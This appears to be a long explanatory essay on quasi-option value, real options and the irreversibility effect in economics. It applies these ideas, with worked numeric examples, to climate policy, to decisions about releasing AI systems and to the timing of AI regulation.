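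A risk-averse version of the company in the running example shows this. Suppose it counts every unit of net loss three times and every unit of net gain once. Releasing the system now would leave it 110 better off if the system is safe and 190 worse off if it isn't. Under this weighting, releasing now is worth 0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 570 = −26. Releasing later without learning anything is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40.

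| | Learns nothing by waiting | Learns the truth by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | Release now: worth 50, against 40 for releasing later | Wait: worth 80, against 50 for releasing now |
| Risk averse | Never release: worth 0, against −26 for releasing now | Wait: worth 80, against 0 for never releasing |

In the left-hand column, neither company waits. The risk-neutral company releases the system and the risk-averse company shelves it. Milder risk aversion wouldn't give the second company a reason to wait either. If it gave losses only double weight, releasing now would be worth 12 and releasing later without learning would be worth 0, so it would release now.

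Both companies wait in the right-hand column, even though the risk-neutral one doesn't mind risk. The prospect of learning changes the risk-neutral company's choice from "now" to "later" and the risk-averse company's choice from "never" to "later", so it makes the risk-averse company more willing to release the system eventually.

Risk aversion can still change the size of quasi-option value. Here it doubles it, from 40 to 80, because the risk-averse company would get nothing from an uninformed decision. (Economists distinguish risk aversion from prudence, a separate feature of preferences that matters when a decision-maker can choose how much to do.)

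Calling someone timid therefore does not answer their argument for delay if the argument is that people will know more later. Someone whose only argument is that a technology's risks are unacceptable has given a reason to reject it, but to justify a delay they need to explain what would change in the meantime.

### Freeman's error

Freeman, who had helped develop the older concept of option value, mistook the net benefit of waiting for quasi-option value in 1984. He appeared to reject Arrow and Fisher's claim that the prospect of information strengthens the case for postponing development. In their reply, Fisher and Hanemann trace the disagreement to the definition of quasi-option value.

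Freeman's planner decides how much of a piece of land to develop in each of two periods. The benefits are certain in the first period but may turn out to be positive or negative in the second. Freeman defined quasi-option value as the value of waiting to learn minus the value of developing immediately. This subtracts the first period's benefits, which don't depend on learning. In the running example, his definition gives (1 − p)H − B, but quasi-option value is (1 − p)H.

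Both sides were partly right. When B is 45, a company that ignores learning expects to lose 45 by waiting, when it would really lose 5. Quasi-option value is the size of this error, 40, even though the company is right to release the system at once.

So Arrow and Fisher were right about the direction of the correction. Freeman was right that waiting can still be a mistake, and was wrong only in the label he used.

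The terminology remains unsettled. When acting now is better than never acting, the measure that the OECD calls quasi-option value is the same as Freeman's. The OECD's chapter begins by citing Traeger's proof that quasi-option value and the financial concept are distinct, and ends by calling them "the same".

### Errors in practice

The most common danger is using one of these values in a rule designed for another. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone, as the last section explained, ignores the chance to release the system later. Comparing net present value with the Dixit–Pindyck value is also wrong, because any positive Dixit–Pindyck value means that waiting is better. The widget factory has a net present value of $600 and a Dixit–Pindyck value of $173, so this comparison would lead the firm to invest now when it should wait.

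Dixit and Pindyck add to the confusion when they write, in a passage that the OECD quotes, that a firm should count the lost option value as part of the cost of an investment. This is correct if "option value" means the full $773 that the opportunity is worth to a firm that waits. The total cost of the factory is then $2,373, more than the $2,200 that its output is worth today, so the firm waits. If the firm adds only $173, the total cost is $1,773 and it builds too early.

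Another error is to count the gain from learning twice. This can happen when analysts add quasi-option value to the other kinds of value they list for a natural asset, such as its value to visitors and its *existence value*, which is what people would pay simply to know that it is there. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) defines the value of a facility's unknown non-use effects as the sum of quasi-option value and existence value. Quasi-option value then counts in favour of building the facility, and the paper notes that this effect runs in the opposite direction from Arrow and Fisher's.

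Planners of a new laboratory should count the valuable knowledge it may well produce. But adding quasi-option value to an analysis that already allows for better decisions later counts the same benefit twice. With B at 45, waiting to learn is worth 80 and releasing now is worth 85. The 80 already includes a quasi-option value of 40, so an analyst who adds it again gets 120 and wrongly tells the company to wait. Adding it is correct only if the analyst started with 40, the value of waiting without learning.

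In a textbook quoted by the OECD, Freeman and colleagues call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". They argue that anyone who can already calculate the best decision does not need to calculate quasi-option value as well.

It is also a mistake to conclude from a positive quasi-option value alone that waiting is best. The value is positive whenever something the decision-maker might learn would change the decision, which is true of many decisions that people should make today. *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, comes close to this mistake in arguing against early laws on AI. It observes that technology changes faster than regulation, and draws on the theory of "real options", which applies the idea of a financial option to business decisions. It says that there is value in waiting to see where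 problems arise, and that with new technologies the best response to a widening gap between technology and regulation is often to wait.

The first claim is very plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. Whether legislators should wait also depends on how much harm a law would prevent in the meantime, which corresponds to B in the running example. That harm may be small in a new market, but this has to be shown case by case. The same objection applies to a campaigner who says that AI companies should pause because researchers will know more in a year, without comparing that benefit with what would be lost by pausing.

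Finally, the result depends on whose gains and losses go into the calculation. The Dixit–Pindyck value usually describes a firm's profits, while Arrow and Fisher were thinking of benefits to society. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses should adopt AI, correctly states that a firm facing an irreversible cost and an uncertain return should generally want more than a positive net present value before it commits. But the irreversible cost in the model is the money the firm spends installing the system, so a firm could follow this rule perfectly and still ignore harm to other people.

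Suppose the company in the running example bears only a fifth of the damage from an unsafe system, or 40 out of 200, and keeps all the benefits. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 80 − 8 = 82 to the company, and waiting to learn is worth 80. The company's Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore zero and it releases the system at once, although waiting would be better by 30 once everyone's losses are included.

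## When the prospect of learning does not call for caution

The examples so far have mostly been choices between acting now and holding back. Many real decisions are about how much to do, such as how much forest to clear or how many people to give access to an AI system. In those cases the prospect of learning can be a reason to do more today, even if the action is irreversible.

### When a step comes only whole

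When an irreversible step is all-or-nothing, as in the running example, better information can raise the value of waiting but not the value of acting. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that, as a result, anyone who would wait with poor information would also wait with better information, whatever their attitude to risk.

The proof holds only if the step is completely irreversible. Suppose the company in the running example thinks its system has only an even chance of being safe, but can withdraw it after the first period, at a cost of 15, in time to prevent the harm. If the company will learn nothing, it would have to withdraw the system as a precaution, so releasing it now is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the company never releases it.

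If the company will learn the truth, it pays for a withdrawal only when the system is unsafe. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 50 − 7.5 = 52.5, and waiting is worth 50. So the prospect of learning leads the company to release the system at once. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, concluded that when a planner can restore developed land at a fixed cost per unit, there is no general rule for whether expecting to learn should mean more or less development now.

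### Releasing a little

Arrow and Fisher allowed their planner to develop any fraction of the land, but the benefits in their model are proportional to the area developed, as Attanasi and Montesano (2010) point out in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*. If the first hectare is worth developing, so is the last, and the planner develops either all of the land or none of it.

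Partial development makes sense when the first units are worth more than later ones. Suppose the company can release its system to any share x of its users. It can add users in the second period but can't take the system away from anyone. It starts with the people who need the system most, so the immediate benefit is 80x − 40x². The later gain or harm is proportional to the share of users who end up with the system. The system again has an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

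If the company will learn nothing, it should release the system to everyone now, because it would do so later anyway. If it will learn the truth, each extra 1 per cent of users served now adds 0.4 to the expected harm (0.2 × 200, divided by 100). The immediate benefit of each extra 1 per cent falls from 0.8 for the first users to zero for the last. It reaches 0.4 when half the users have the system, so the company should stop there. A release to half the users is worth 30 + 80 − 20 = 90, compared with 80 for releasing to everyone or to nobody.

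So learning still calls for caution here, though the company does not hold back entirely. The calculation leaves out anything the company might learn from the early users themselves. Epstein proved a similar result for a planner who can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never restore it. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave today. He assumes that the total benefit is the sum of the two periods' benefits, and that paving today affects the later period only by reducing the farmland left to choose from.

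### Epstein's condition

Epstein also found a test that covers both the cases where learning calls for caution and those where it doesn't. He treats one source of information as better than another if anyone would do at least as well with it, whatever decision they face. Better information leaves people's later beliefs more spread out around the same average. For example, a company that thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe will still think so if it learns nothing. If it will learn the truth, its belief will move to either 100 per cent or zero, but will still be 80 per cent on average.

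Let x₁ be the first choice and q the probability of safety that the company will believe in when it makes its second choice. J(x₁, q) is the most that it can then expect to get. J′(x₁, q) is the *marginal value* of the first choice, meaning how much J changes for each extra unit of x₁. Epstein's theorem says that:

- if J′ is concave in q, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged;
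- if J′ is convex in q, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged;
- if J′ is neither, better information can do either, depending on the beliefs and the information in question.

A concave curve bends downwards, like an arch, and a convex one bends upwards, like a bowl. The average height of a concave curve at two points is lower than its height midway between them, so spreading out beliefs lowers the average marginal value of the first choice. With more than two possible outcomes, q is a list of probabilities instead of a single number, but the theorem is the same.

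In the example of partial release, J′ is the smaller of 0 and 300q − 200. If q is above two-thirds, the company will release the system to everyone in the second period, so it won't matter that some users already have it. Below two-thirds, the company would prefer that nobody had it, and J′ falls linearly to −200 at q = 0, which makes the curve concave. If the company learns nothing, q stays at 0.8 and J′ is 0. If it learns the truth, J′ has an 80 per cent chance of being 0 and a 20 per cent chance of being −200, for an average of −40. This expected loss is why the company limited the release to half the users.

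### When today's choice changes what later choices are worth

An early release affected the company's later position only because the company could not take the system back. Often an early choice also changes how much good or harm a later one will do. For example, the danger of breathing in more asbestos seems to depend on how long a person has already been exposed to it. Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, showed that in such cases the prospect of learning can favor less caution. Hanemann also warned that some of his conclusions about quasi-option value needed modifying when a planner can choose among many levels of development.

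An invented example shows how this can happen. A lake can absorb 100 units of pollution in total, and a town divides them between today and later. Each unit used today produces one unit of goods and cannot be used again. Later, the town will have to adopt one of two new processes for whatever units it has left. One process will produce four units of goods per unit of pollution and the other only one, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Researchers may or may not find out which is better before the town has to choose.

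The right amount of pollution today depends on how the town's satisfaction rises with the goods it has. The table gives three versions of this relationship that economists commonly use. *Relative risk aversion* is the standard measure of how strongly someone dislikes a gamble over a given proportion of what they have.

| Satisfaction from an amount y of goods | Relative risk aversion | Pollution today if the town learns nothing | Pollution today if it learns which process is better |
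|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of y | 0.5 | 31 | 20 |
| Logarithm of y | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| −1/y | 2 | 56 | 67 |

In the first row, if the town saves s units for later and learns nothing, its expected satisfaction from them is the average of √(4s) and √s, or 1.5√s. If it learns which process is better, this rises to 2√s. The prospect of learning makes saving more worthwhile, so the town pollutes less today.

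In the last row, learning has the opposite effect, even though the pollution is irreversible and the town dislikes risk more. Satisfaction of −1/y falls steeply when goods are scarce, so the town cares above all about not being poor in either period. If it learns nothing, it saves 44 units, which will become either 44 or 177 units of goods. If it expects to know which process is better, it saves only 33, because those will certainly produce 133.

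Epstein found the same threshold in a savings problem where a person learns about the return on their money before deciding how much to keep invested. Better information raises savings if relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers them if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it equals 1 (logarithmic utility).

### Prudence

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked when standard economics supports this principle, that is, when the prospect of scientists learning more about a danger is a reason for society to do more to prevent it now.

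Gollier and colleagues model people who consume a good in two periods. Part of what they consume in the first period stays in the environment, and in the second period the accumulated amount causes harm of unknown severity. Between the two periods, scientists learn something about the severity. In this model, better information calls for less consumption in the first period only if *prudence* is at least twice as great as risk aversion.

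Prudence is a tendency to prepare for risk, as opposed to a dislike of it. A prudent person saves more when their future income becomes less certain, even if its average stays the same. The economist Miles Kimball introduced the measure in 1990. If v is satisfaction and v′, v″ and v‴ are its first, second and third derivatives, then

absolute risk aversion A = −v″/v′

absolute prudence P = −v‴/v″

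and the condition is P ≥ 2A. In the town example, P is three times A with the square root, exactly twice A with the logarithm and one and a half times A with −1/y. This is why the town pollutes less in the first case and more in the last.

Two effects compete in the model, as they do in the town. Society uses the good better when it knows more, so it can expect to be better off later and has less reason to limit its consumption now. The strength of this effect depends on risk aversion. But society will also respond strongly to whatever it learns, which makes its later exposure to the danger harder to predict today. A prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now.

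The number two comes from a calculation for small risks, in which the part of J′ that depends on beliefs is a positive number multiplied by (2A − P) × m²/s. Here m is the average net benefit of consuming another unit, and s is the average of its square. Better information raises the average of m²/s or leaves it unchanged. So it lowers the marginal value of early consumption when P is greater than 2A, and raises it when P is smaller.

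The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. Gollier and colleagues proved that it is sufficient if the risk is small, if the severity can take only two values, or if preferences belong to a family that includes all three rows of the table. For any preferences outside this family, better information calls for less consumption today in some circumstances and more in others.

This makes it hard to derive the precautionary principle from the prospect of learning alone. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and the figure that would explain the high returns on shares is around 30. If the true figure is near 30, better information calls for more early consumption in their model. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich name another possible basis for the principle, aversion to ambiguity, or dislike of not knowing the odds.

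Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution but doesn't settle it. Gollier and colleagues ran simulations in which society could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, this limit made better information an even stronger reason to cut early consumption. With logarithmic utility, information had no effect until it was good enough that society might want to remove some of the stock, after which it reduced early consumption. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the limit favoured lower early consumption, but the prospect of learning otherwise favoured higher. A small improvement in poor information slightly lowered early consumption, while the same improvement in better information raised it.

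### How general the problem is

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, worked out exactly when the direction is predictable. They consider anyone who makes a choice x₁, learns something about an unknown fact θ and then makes another choice x₂, with a payoff U(θ, x₁, x₂). For most payoffs the effect of better information is ambiguous. To have the same direction whatever people believe, the payoff must satisfy

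U₁₂ + d·U₂₂ = M·U₂

for every possible θ. The subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to the two choices, and d and M can depend on the choices but not on θ. Here d is how far the best second choice moves when the first one changes. If x₂ is a single number, better information raises x₁ when M plus the derivative of d with respect to x₂ is never negative, and lowers it when that sum is never positive.

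Roughly, the equation means that one can describe the second choice so that the best option depends on beliefs and not on the first choice. Epstein's savings problem is an example, because the best *fraction* of wealth to keep invested doesn't depend on how much wealth there is.

Salanié and Treich's intuition for the result is that better information encourages choices that make later mistakes more harmful, because someone who will be well informed expects to make fewer mistakes. This explains all three rows of the town example. With the square root, choosing the wrong process lowers satisfaction by √s, which grows with the amount saved, so learning encourages saving. With −1/y, the loss is 0.75/s, which grows as savings shrink, so learning encourages spending. With the logarithm, the loss is the same however much the town saves, so learning does not affect saving.

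This contradicts the intuition that people who expect to learn should keep their options open. Even Arrow and Fisher's result is sensitive to how irreversibility is modelled. Salanié and Treich took a similar forest example and replaced the absolute limit on reversing a decision with costs that rise smoothly. Whether the prospect of learning called for more or less caution then depended on how quickly the curvature of those costs changed, which a planner is unlikely to know.

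Although the effect is ambiguous in general, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists recognise, including in some problems where the first choice affects the value of later ones. The main exception it identifies is a low willingness to shift consumption between periods, as in the last row of the town example.

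### Steps and degrees in AI

Publishing a model's weights, the files that contain what it learned in training, is close to an all-or-nothing step, and nobody can recall the copies. If new information could not improve anything the company does after publishing, Epstein's proof applies, and expecting to learn more is never a reason to publish sooner.

The proof is less exact for society as a whole. Governments and companies could still use new knowledge about the model's dangers after publication, for instance to repair software that the model can attack. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if the knowledge is worth more while the weights are still private. This seems likely if withholding the weights is the best protection available, but it depends on how good the other defences are.

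AI developers make choices of degree, such as how large a model to train, how fast to improve it and how many people to give it to. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually cut the number of users later, at some cost. Its position may be closer to the example with a withdrawal cost of 15 than to the valley, and expecting to learn could justify a wider release than it would otherwise choose.

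Today's choices about size and speed also change what later choices are worth. A company that trains a larger model this year will have a more capable system next year, and misjudging how to use it could do more harm. Someone confident that safety research will prevent such misjudgements might therefore accept the larger model. They could agree with Amodei about how much researchers can now learn and still conclude that companies needn't slow down.

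To answer them, Amodei would need to show that the research will come too late to guide the decisions that matter, or that moving fast now closes off options that people will want back. Either may well be true. If there is a level of capability beyond which people could not regain control of AI systems, crossing it is an all-or-nothing step, even though companies approach it gradually. Nobody knows where that level is or whether it exists, so a company could cross it without knowing.

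## Climate policy, regulation and irreversible costs on both sides

In the examples so far, at least one choice could be reversed. A government that left the valley wild could still build the dam later, and a company that held back its AI system could still release it. In climate policy, neither cutting emissions now nor waiting can be fully reversed. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a country that waits can't take back what it emits in the meantime. A country that cuts early can't recover most of the money it spent if warming turns out to do little harm.

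Both sides of the climate debate can appeal to irreversibility. The OECD notes that people often argue for postponing climate policy because the science is advancing quickly and a delay could avoid irreversibly committing resources. It adds that, if warming is real, the damage grows while governments wait.

### Wasted money and lasting damage

Suppose a country can replace its coal-fired power stations now or in ten years. The cost is 60 either way, and the country can't get the money back. There is an even chance that the stations' emissions are harmless. If they are harmful, those of the next ten years will do damage of 40 and later ones damage of 160. The country will know in ten years whether they are harmful. As before, the numbers are invented and already discounted to the present.

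Replacing the stations now costs 60, and never replacing them costs 100 on average, so the ordinary test favours replacing them. But waiting costs only 50 on average, because the country suffers 40 of damage and then pays 60 for new stations if emissions are harmful, and pays nothing if they aren't. So it should wait. If the next ten years of emissions would cause 80 of damage instead of 40, waiting would cost 70 on average and the country should act now.

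Like G in the running example, the later damage of 160 doesn't affect this choice, because the country avoids it either way. Waiting is better when

chance that the investment proves unnecessary × money lost on it

is greater than

chance that it proves necessary × lasting damage done by waiting.

Here the two sides are 30 and 20. Making either choice easier to reverse can change the answer. The country should replace the stations now if it could sell unneeded equipment for more than a third of what it paid, and wait if it could cheaply remove the carbon before the carbon did any harm.

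Waiting can also waste money. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019) note that polluting infrastructure such as coal-fired power stations is also hard to undo, and that a policy of reducing emissions discourages people from building it. They found that this strengthens the reductions in the short term. If our country spent the ten years building coal-fired stations, and would have to abandon 25 worth of them if the news was bad, waiting would cost 62.5 and it should act now.

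### Which side wins in climate models

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied two kinds of irreversibility that compete in decisions about pollution. A stock externality is harm to others from something that accumulates, like carbon dioxide in the air. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, because they cannot reverse the environmental damage. They may also want to invest less in pollution control, because they cannot recover the investment if it proves unnecessary.

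An earlier three-period model by Kolstad assumes that pollution is permanent and that people learn more about its harm between the first and second periods. If cutting emissions involves no sunk (unrecoverable) costs, faster learning lowers first-period emissions, as in Arrow and Fisher's result. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises this model and adds that Kolstad found temporary emission cuts to be better than permanent ones in a related model of economic growth. A temporary policy commits less money before people learn more about the harm.

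Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, questioned the usual claim that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more today. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't be used to determine whether that prospect justifies higher or lower emissions. They then derived another condition under which the prospect of learning does justify lower emissions.

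The irreversibility of emissions may matter less than it seems because a country can often make up for early emissions by emitting less later. Suppose it emits 100 units this decade and then learns that its total should not exceed 120. It can still meet that limit by emitting only 20 more. Being unable to remove the first 100 matters only if the right total turns out to be below 100. In the power-station example, the country could not compensate this way because it was already going to cut its later emissions to zero.

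In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of global warming. In the model, for most parameter values, a country should cut emissions less today if it expects to get better information about the damage.

Times Higher Education described the research as controversial and said that cutting emissions would be economically damaging, despite the danger of irreversible warming. It also reported Alistair Ulph's claim that increasing emissions might be beneficial. The comparison in the working paper shows that the best cut is smaller with learning than without. This does not establish either point by itself, because the smaller cut could still be large.

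The case for waiting also assumes that people will learn as much by doing nothing as by acting. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argued that even people who doubt that human activity causes warming, and want to know more before acting, have a reason to cut emissions, because seeing how the climate responds would help to show what is causing the change.

### Pindyck's estimate of the size

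Pindyck, who co-wrote the book on investment discussed earlier, worked out in a 2000 journal article how large the effect could be. He describes both irreversibilities in the same terms. A policy that reduces pollution has sunk costs, which make the ordinary test too favourable to acting now. It also has what he calls "sunk benefits", the lasting damage it prevents, which make the test too unfavourable.

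In his main example, a country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. About 2 per cent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year, and each ton in the stock currently does $20 of damage a year. The government can end the emissions for good at a sunk cost of $2 billion. It discounts the future at 4 per cent a year.

In Pindyck's model, the damage per ton of pollutant drifts up or down at random, typically by about 20 per cent in a year, but its expected value stays the same. The government keeps learning but is always uncertain about future damage, whereas Arrow and Fisher's planner eventually learns the truth. Pindyck thought his assumption was more realistic for global warming because he saw little sign that the uncertainty would ever go away.

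At $20 of damage a ton, ending the emissions brings benefits of $2.5 billion at a cost of $2 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. Under the ordinary cost-benefit test, the government would adopt the policy once damage reached $16 a ton. Uncertainty doubles that threshold to $32.

The trigger rises steeply as the future becomes less certain. The last column applies Pindyck's formula to a pollutant that never disappears.

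| Typical yearly change in damage per ton | Damage that triggers the policy, if 2 per cent of the stock disappears each year | Damage that triggers the policy, if the pollutant is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | $11 |
| 20 per cent | $32 | $21 |
| 40 per cent | $60 | $40 |
| 60 per cent | $101 | $68 |
| 80 per cent | $158 | $106 |

A permanent pollutant lowers the trigger by a third in every row, so irreversible damage makes earlier action worthwhile. But even for a permanent pollutant, uncertainty doubles the trigger at 20 per cent.

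This is because adopting the policy commits the country to the whole cost of permanently ending its emissions, while waiting another month commits it only to that month's emissions. The government can reconsider every month, and it gives up little each time it waits.

Pindyck found much the same when the government could choose how far to cut. In one version with rising costs, more uncertainty made the government cut later but more deeply. Without uncertainty, it would start cutting once damage passed $12 a ton. With yearly changes of only 4.5 per cent, it would wait until damage reached $17 and then cut emissions from 300,000 tons to about 111,000.

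He also let the government tighten its policy gradually, in a version where damage tends to grow by 1 per cent a year. Without uncertainty, the government should immediately cut emissions to about 70,000 tons and then slowly reduce them to zero. The greater the uncertainty, the smaller the first cut should be. Even a small step commits the country to lower emissions from then on, so there is still a reason to wait even when policy can be tightened gradually.

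The direction of these results depends on the assumption that all the costs of the policy are sunk. Pindyck defended this assumption by saying that environmental laws such as the US Clean Air Act commit a country to future costs, but he acknowledged that complete irreversibility may be extreme.

Damage in these examples also builds up smoothly. They include no level of pollution at which an ice sheet collapses, for instance, so a month's delay never does more than a month's worth of harm. If one more month could push the climate past such a threshold, waiting would be a much larger commitment. The same is true of AI if there is a level of capability beyond which people could not regain control.

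### The option to pass a law later

Legislators deciding whether to regulate AI face a choice like the country's. A bad law could impose costs that nobody can recover, and a good law could come too late to prevent lasting harm. By the same comparison, they should wait if the chance that the law proves mistaken, multiplied by the loss they couldn't reverse, is greater than the chance that it proves necessary, multiplied by the lasting harm done before it passes.

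In an American Enterprise Institute article against early AI laws, Will Rinehart writes that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. He argues that when they consider a new regulation, they should count both its immediate net benefits and the value of staying flexible. In this argument, passing the law is the irreversible step, and waiting lets legislators learn where problems arise.

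The argument is incomplete without a reason to think laws are hard to undo. If legislators could amend a bad law quickly and easily, they would lose little by passing it and learning from the result. Rinehart warns that a poorly designed law could leave people worse off, but he doesn't argue that it would be hard to repeal.

He does consider the downside of waiting. When critics say the risks are too high, he replies that AI is already subject to a great deal of law, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, as well as consumer protection and the power to recall products. This is a fair point, because existing law still applies while legislators wait to pass an AI law. But the number of documents doesn't show that they would prevent the harms critics have in mind, some of which may involve systems unlike any that existing rules were written for.

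Rinehart also says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. That is plausible only if people would still have time to act after detecting the danger. Legislators who wait to see where problems arise may learn of a problem because it has harmed somebody, and that harm is part of the cost of waiting.

He also says that uncertainty about future rules is a risk for companies, which he thinks helps explain why Meta supported a federal law on children's apps. The company would rather comply with one federal law than with many state laws and court rulings. But he argues that rushing to give companies certainty through badly designed state laws could do more harm than good.

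AEI has also published an argument for building AI governance quickly. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues that the gap between AI and its governance widens with time, and that delay in building institutional capacity becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. It recommends that the federal government work closely with the leading AI companies so that agencies can anticipate new developments.

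### Break-even analysis and caution

In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) examine how governments could assess an AI rule when its costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. They doubt that standard cost-benefit analysis suits such a case and consider three alternatives: break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle.

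In a break-even analysis, officials ask how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a rule would cost 4 and might prevent a disaster that would cause damage of 200. The expected benefit covers the cost if the rule lowers the chance of disaster by at least two percentage points. Officials don't need to know how likely the disaster is, only whether a reduction of that size is believable.

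This comparison is between having the rule and never having it, so it doesn't show when to introduce it. Suppose the cost is sunk and there is an even chance that a year's research would show the rule to be unnecessary. Waiting a year then saves 2 on average. It is worthwhile only if there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the disaster happens that year and the rule would have prevented it. Officials may find this probability as hard to judge as the first.

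Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, given the potential harm. They combine this caution with real options analysis by treating regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. Governments would monitor whether their rules work and how AI develops, and reconsider their decisions when new evidence arrives.

So they worry most about irreversible harm from AI, while Rinehart worries about getting the law wrong. They are cautious mainly because a near-existential harm while a government waited would outweigh almost anything it could save by waiting. Governments would learn from applying the rules as well as from watching the technology.

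This advice is sound only if governments can revise or abandon a rule. In the power-station example, the country should act at once if it could recover more than a third of its money. Likewise, the easier it is to change a rule, the weaker the option argument for postponing it. Some losses would remain, however, because repealing a mistaken rule can't restore the benefits of AI that it delayed.

### Radical optionality

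In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI recommend that governments avoid restrictive AI rules for now but quickly build the capacity to regulate well. They assume that transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years. They also assume that nobody can predict its dangers well, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that governments will need years to build the capacity for it.

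They add that regulation tends to be hard to change once a government has committed to it, and give examples of rules that quickly went out of date. The United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

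A mistaken definition is evidence that early rules go wrong, but it doesn't show that they are always hard to correct. Winter and Bullock themselves recommend leaving definitions to an agency that can update them, and writing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Both methods make regulation more reversible. If they work well, they improve the rules that governments eventually make and also weaken the case for delaying binding rules.

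The proposal's main strength is that it separates the decision to pass restrictive rules from the decision to build capacity. Winter and Bullock think the rules can wait but capacity can't, because governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and design flexible powers. If governments start only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Winter and Bullock therefore take full account of the harm from delay when they consider capacity.

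They also don't assume that information will arrive by itself. They want developers to report their models' risks to governments, publish their safety policies and submit to independent audits, and they want the law to protect employees who report dangers. A legislature that waits without these measures is like the company in the running example that postpones its release and learns nothing, for which waiting is worth only 40 instead of 80.

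Reporting seems to require little effort. They estimate that a proposed US rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. But they also argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even if 95 per cent of measures were wasted, a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. That follows from the stakes they assume, but only for measures that do no harm when they fail.

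Creating a powerful regulator may be hard to reverse, because governments rarely find it easy to abolish an agency. Bullock (2026) accepts that, to a libertarian, the proposal might look like giving the government a hammer and promising that it won't start "hallucinating nails". He can't guarantee that nobody will abuse the new powers. He still expects companies to benefit, because a sudden public demand for regulation would do them less damage if a competent agency already existed to respond to it.

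Winter and Bullock account less fully for the harms of delaying binding rules. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk, since authoritarian states would continue AI research, and they point out that advanced AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. But they also give an example of what delay can allow. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and a company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law, even though it might have done significant harm.

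They accept that governments may need substantive rules if AI starts to pose serious dangers to public safety, but someone still has to decide when that point has come. Reports and audits help only if they reveal the danger early enough for a legislature to act. The government in Pindyck's model had an advantage because it could see the damage rising towards the level at which it would act.

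## Which steps in AI development can be undone

Developers can withdraw some AI systems after release but not others, whereas in the running example release was always permanent. Release is also only one of several steps that might be irreversible. A developer first trains the system and uses it internally, and may later publish its files or the methods behind it. Firms and governments may come to depend on it, and in the worst case people may lose control of it. The argument for waiting is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

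### Acts and consequences

A company can switch off a *hosted model*, which runs on the company's own servers, but this may not undo the consequences of having offered it. If someone has already used the model to steal a hospital's records, switching it off won't make those records private again. Conversely, a company that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, but if the model is weak, the company may never want to.

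The table separates the two for seven steps, roughly in order from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Step | Who can reverse it, and how | Cost of reversing it | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a system | The developer, by deleting the files | The money spent on training | Stolen copies, and any harm the system did during training |
| Using it inside the company | The developer, by stopping | Slower work | Harm to outsiders, and whatever the system helped to build |
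| Offering it as a hosted model | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Lost revenue and disrupted customers | Harm already done, and anything users obtained |
| Depending on it | Users, by switching to something else | Small at first, growing with time | Harm done during the change |
| Publishing its weights | Nobody, though websites can delete their own copies | Not applicable | Every other copy |
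| Publishing the methods behind it | Nobody | Not applicable | The knowledge |
| Losing control of it | Perhaps the developer or a government, if they act early | Unknown, possibly enormous | Possibly everything |

### Harm before release

Training looks easy to reverse because a developer that dislikes the result can delete it and lose only money. In the running example, a system that is never released has a value of zero, which reflects a similar idea.

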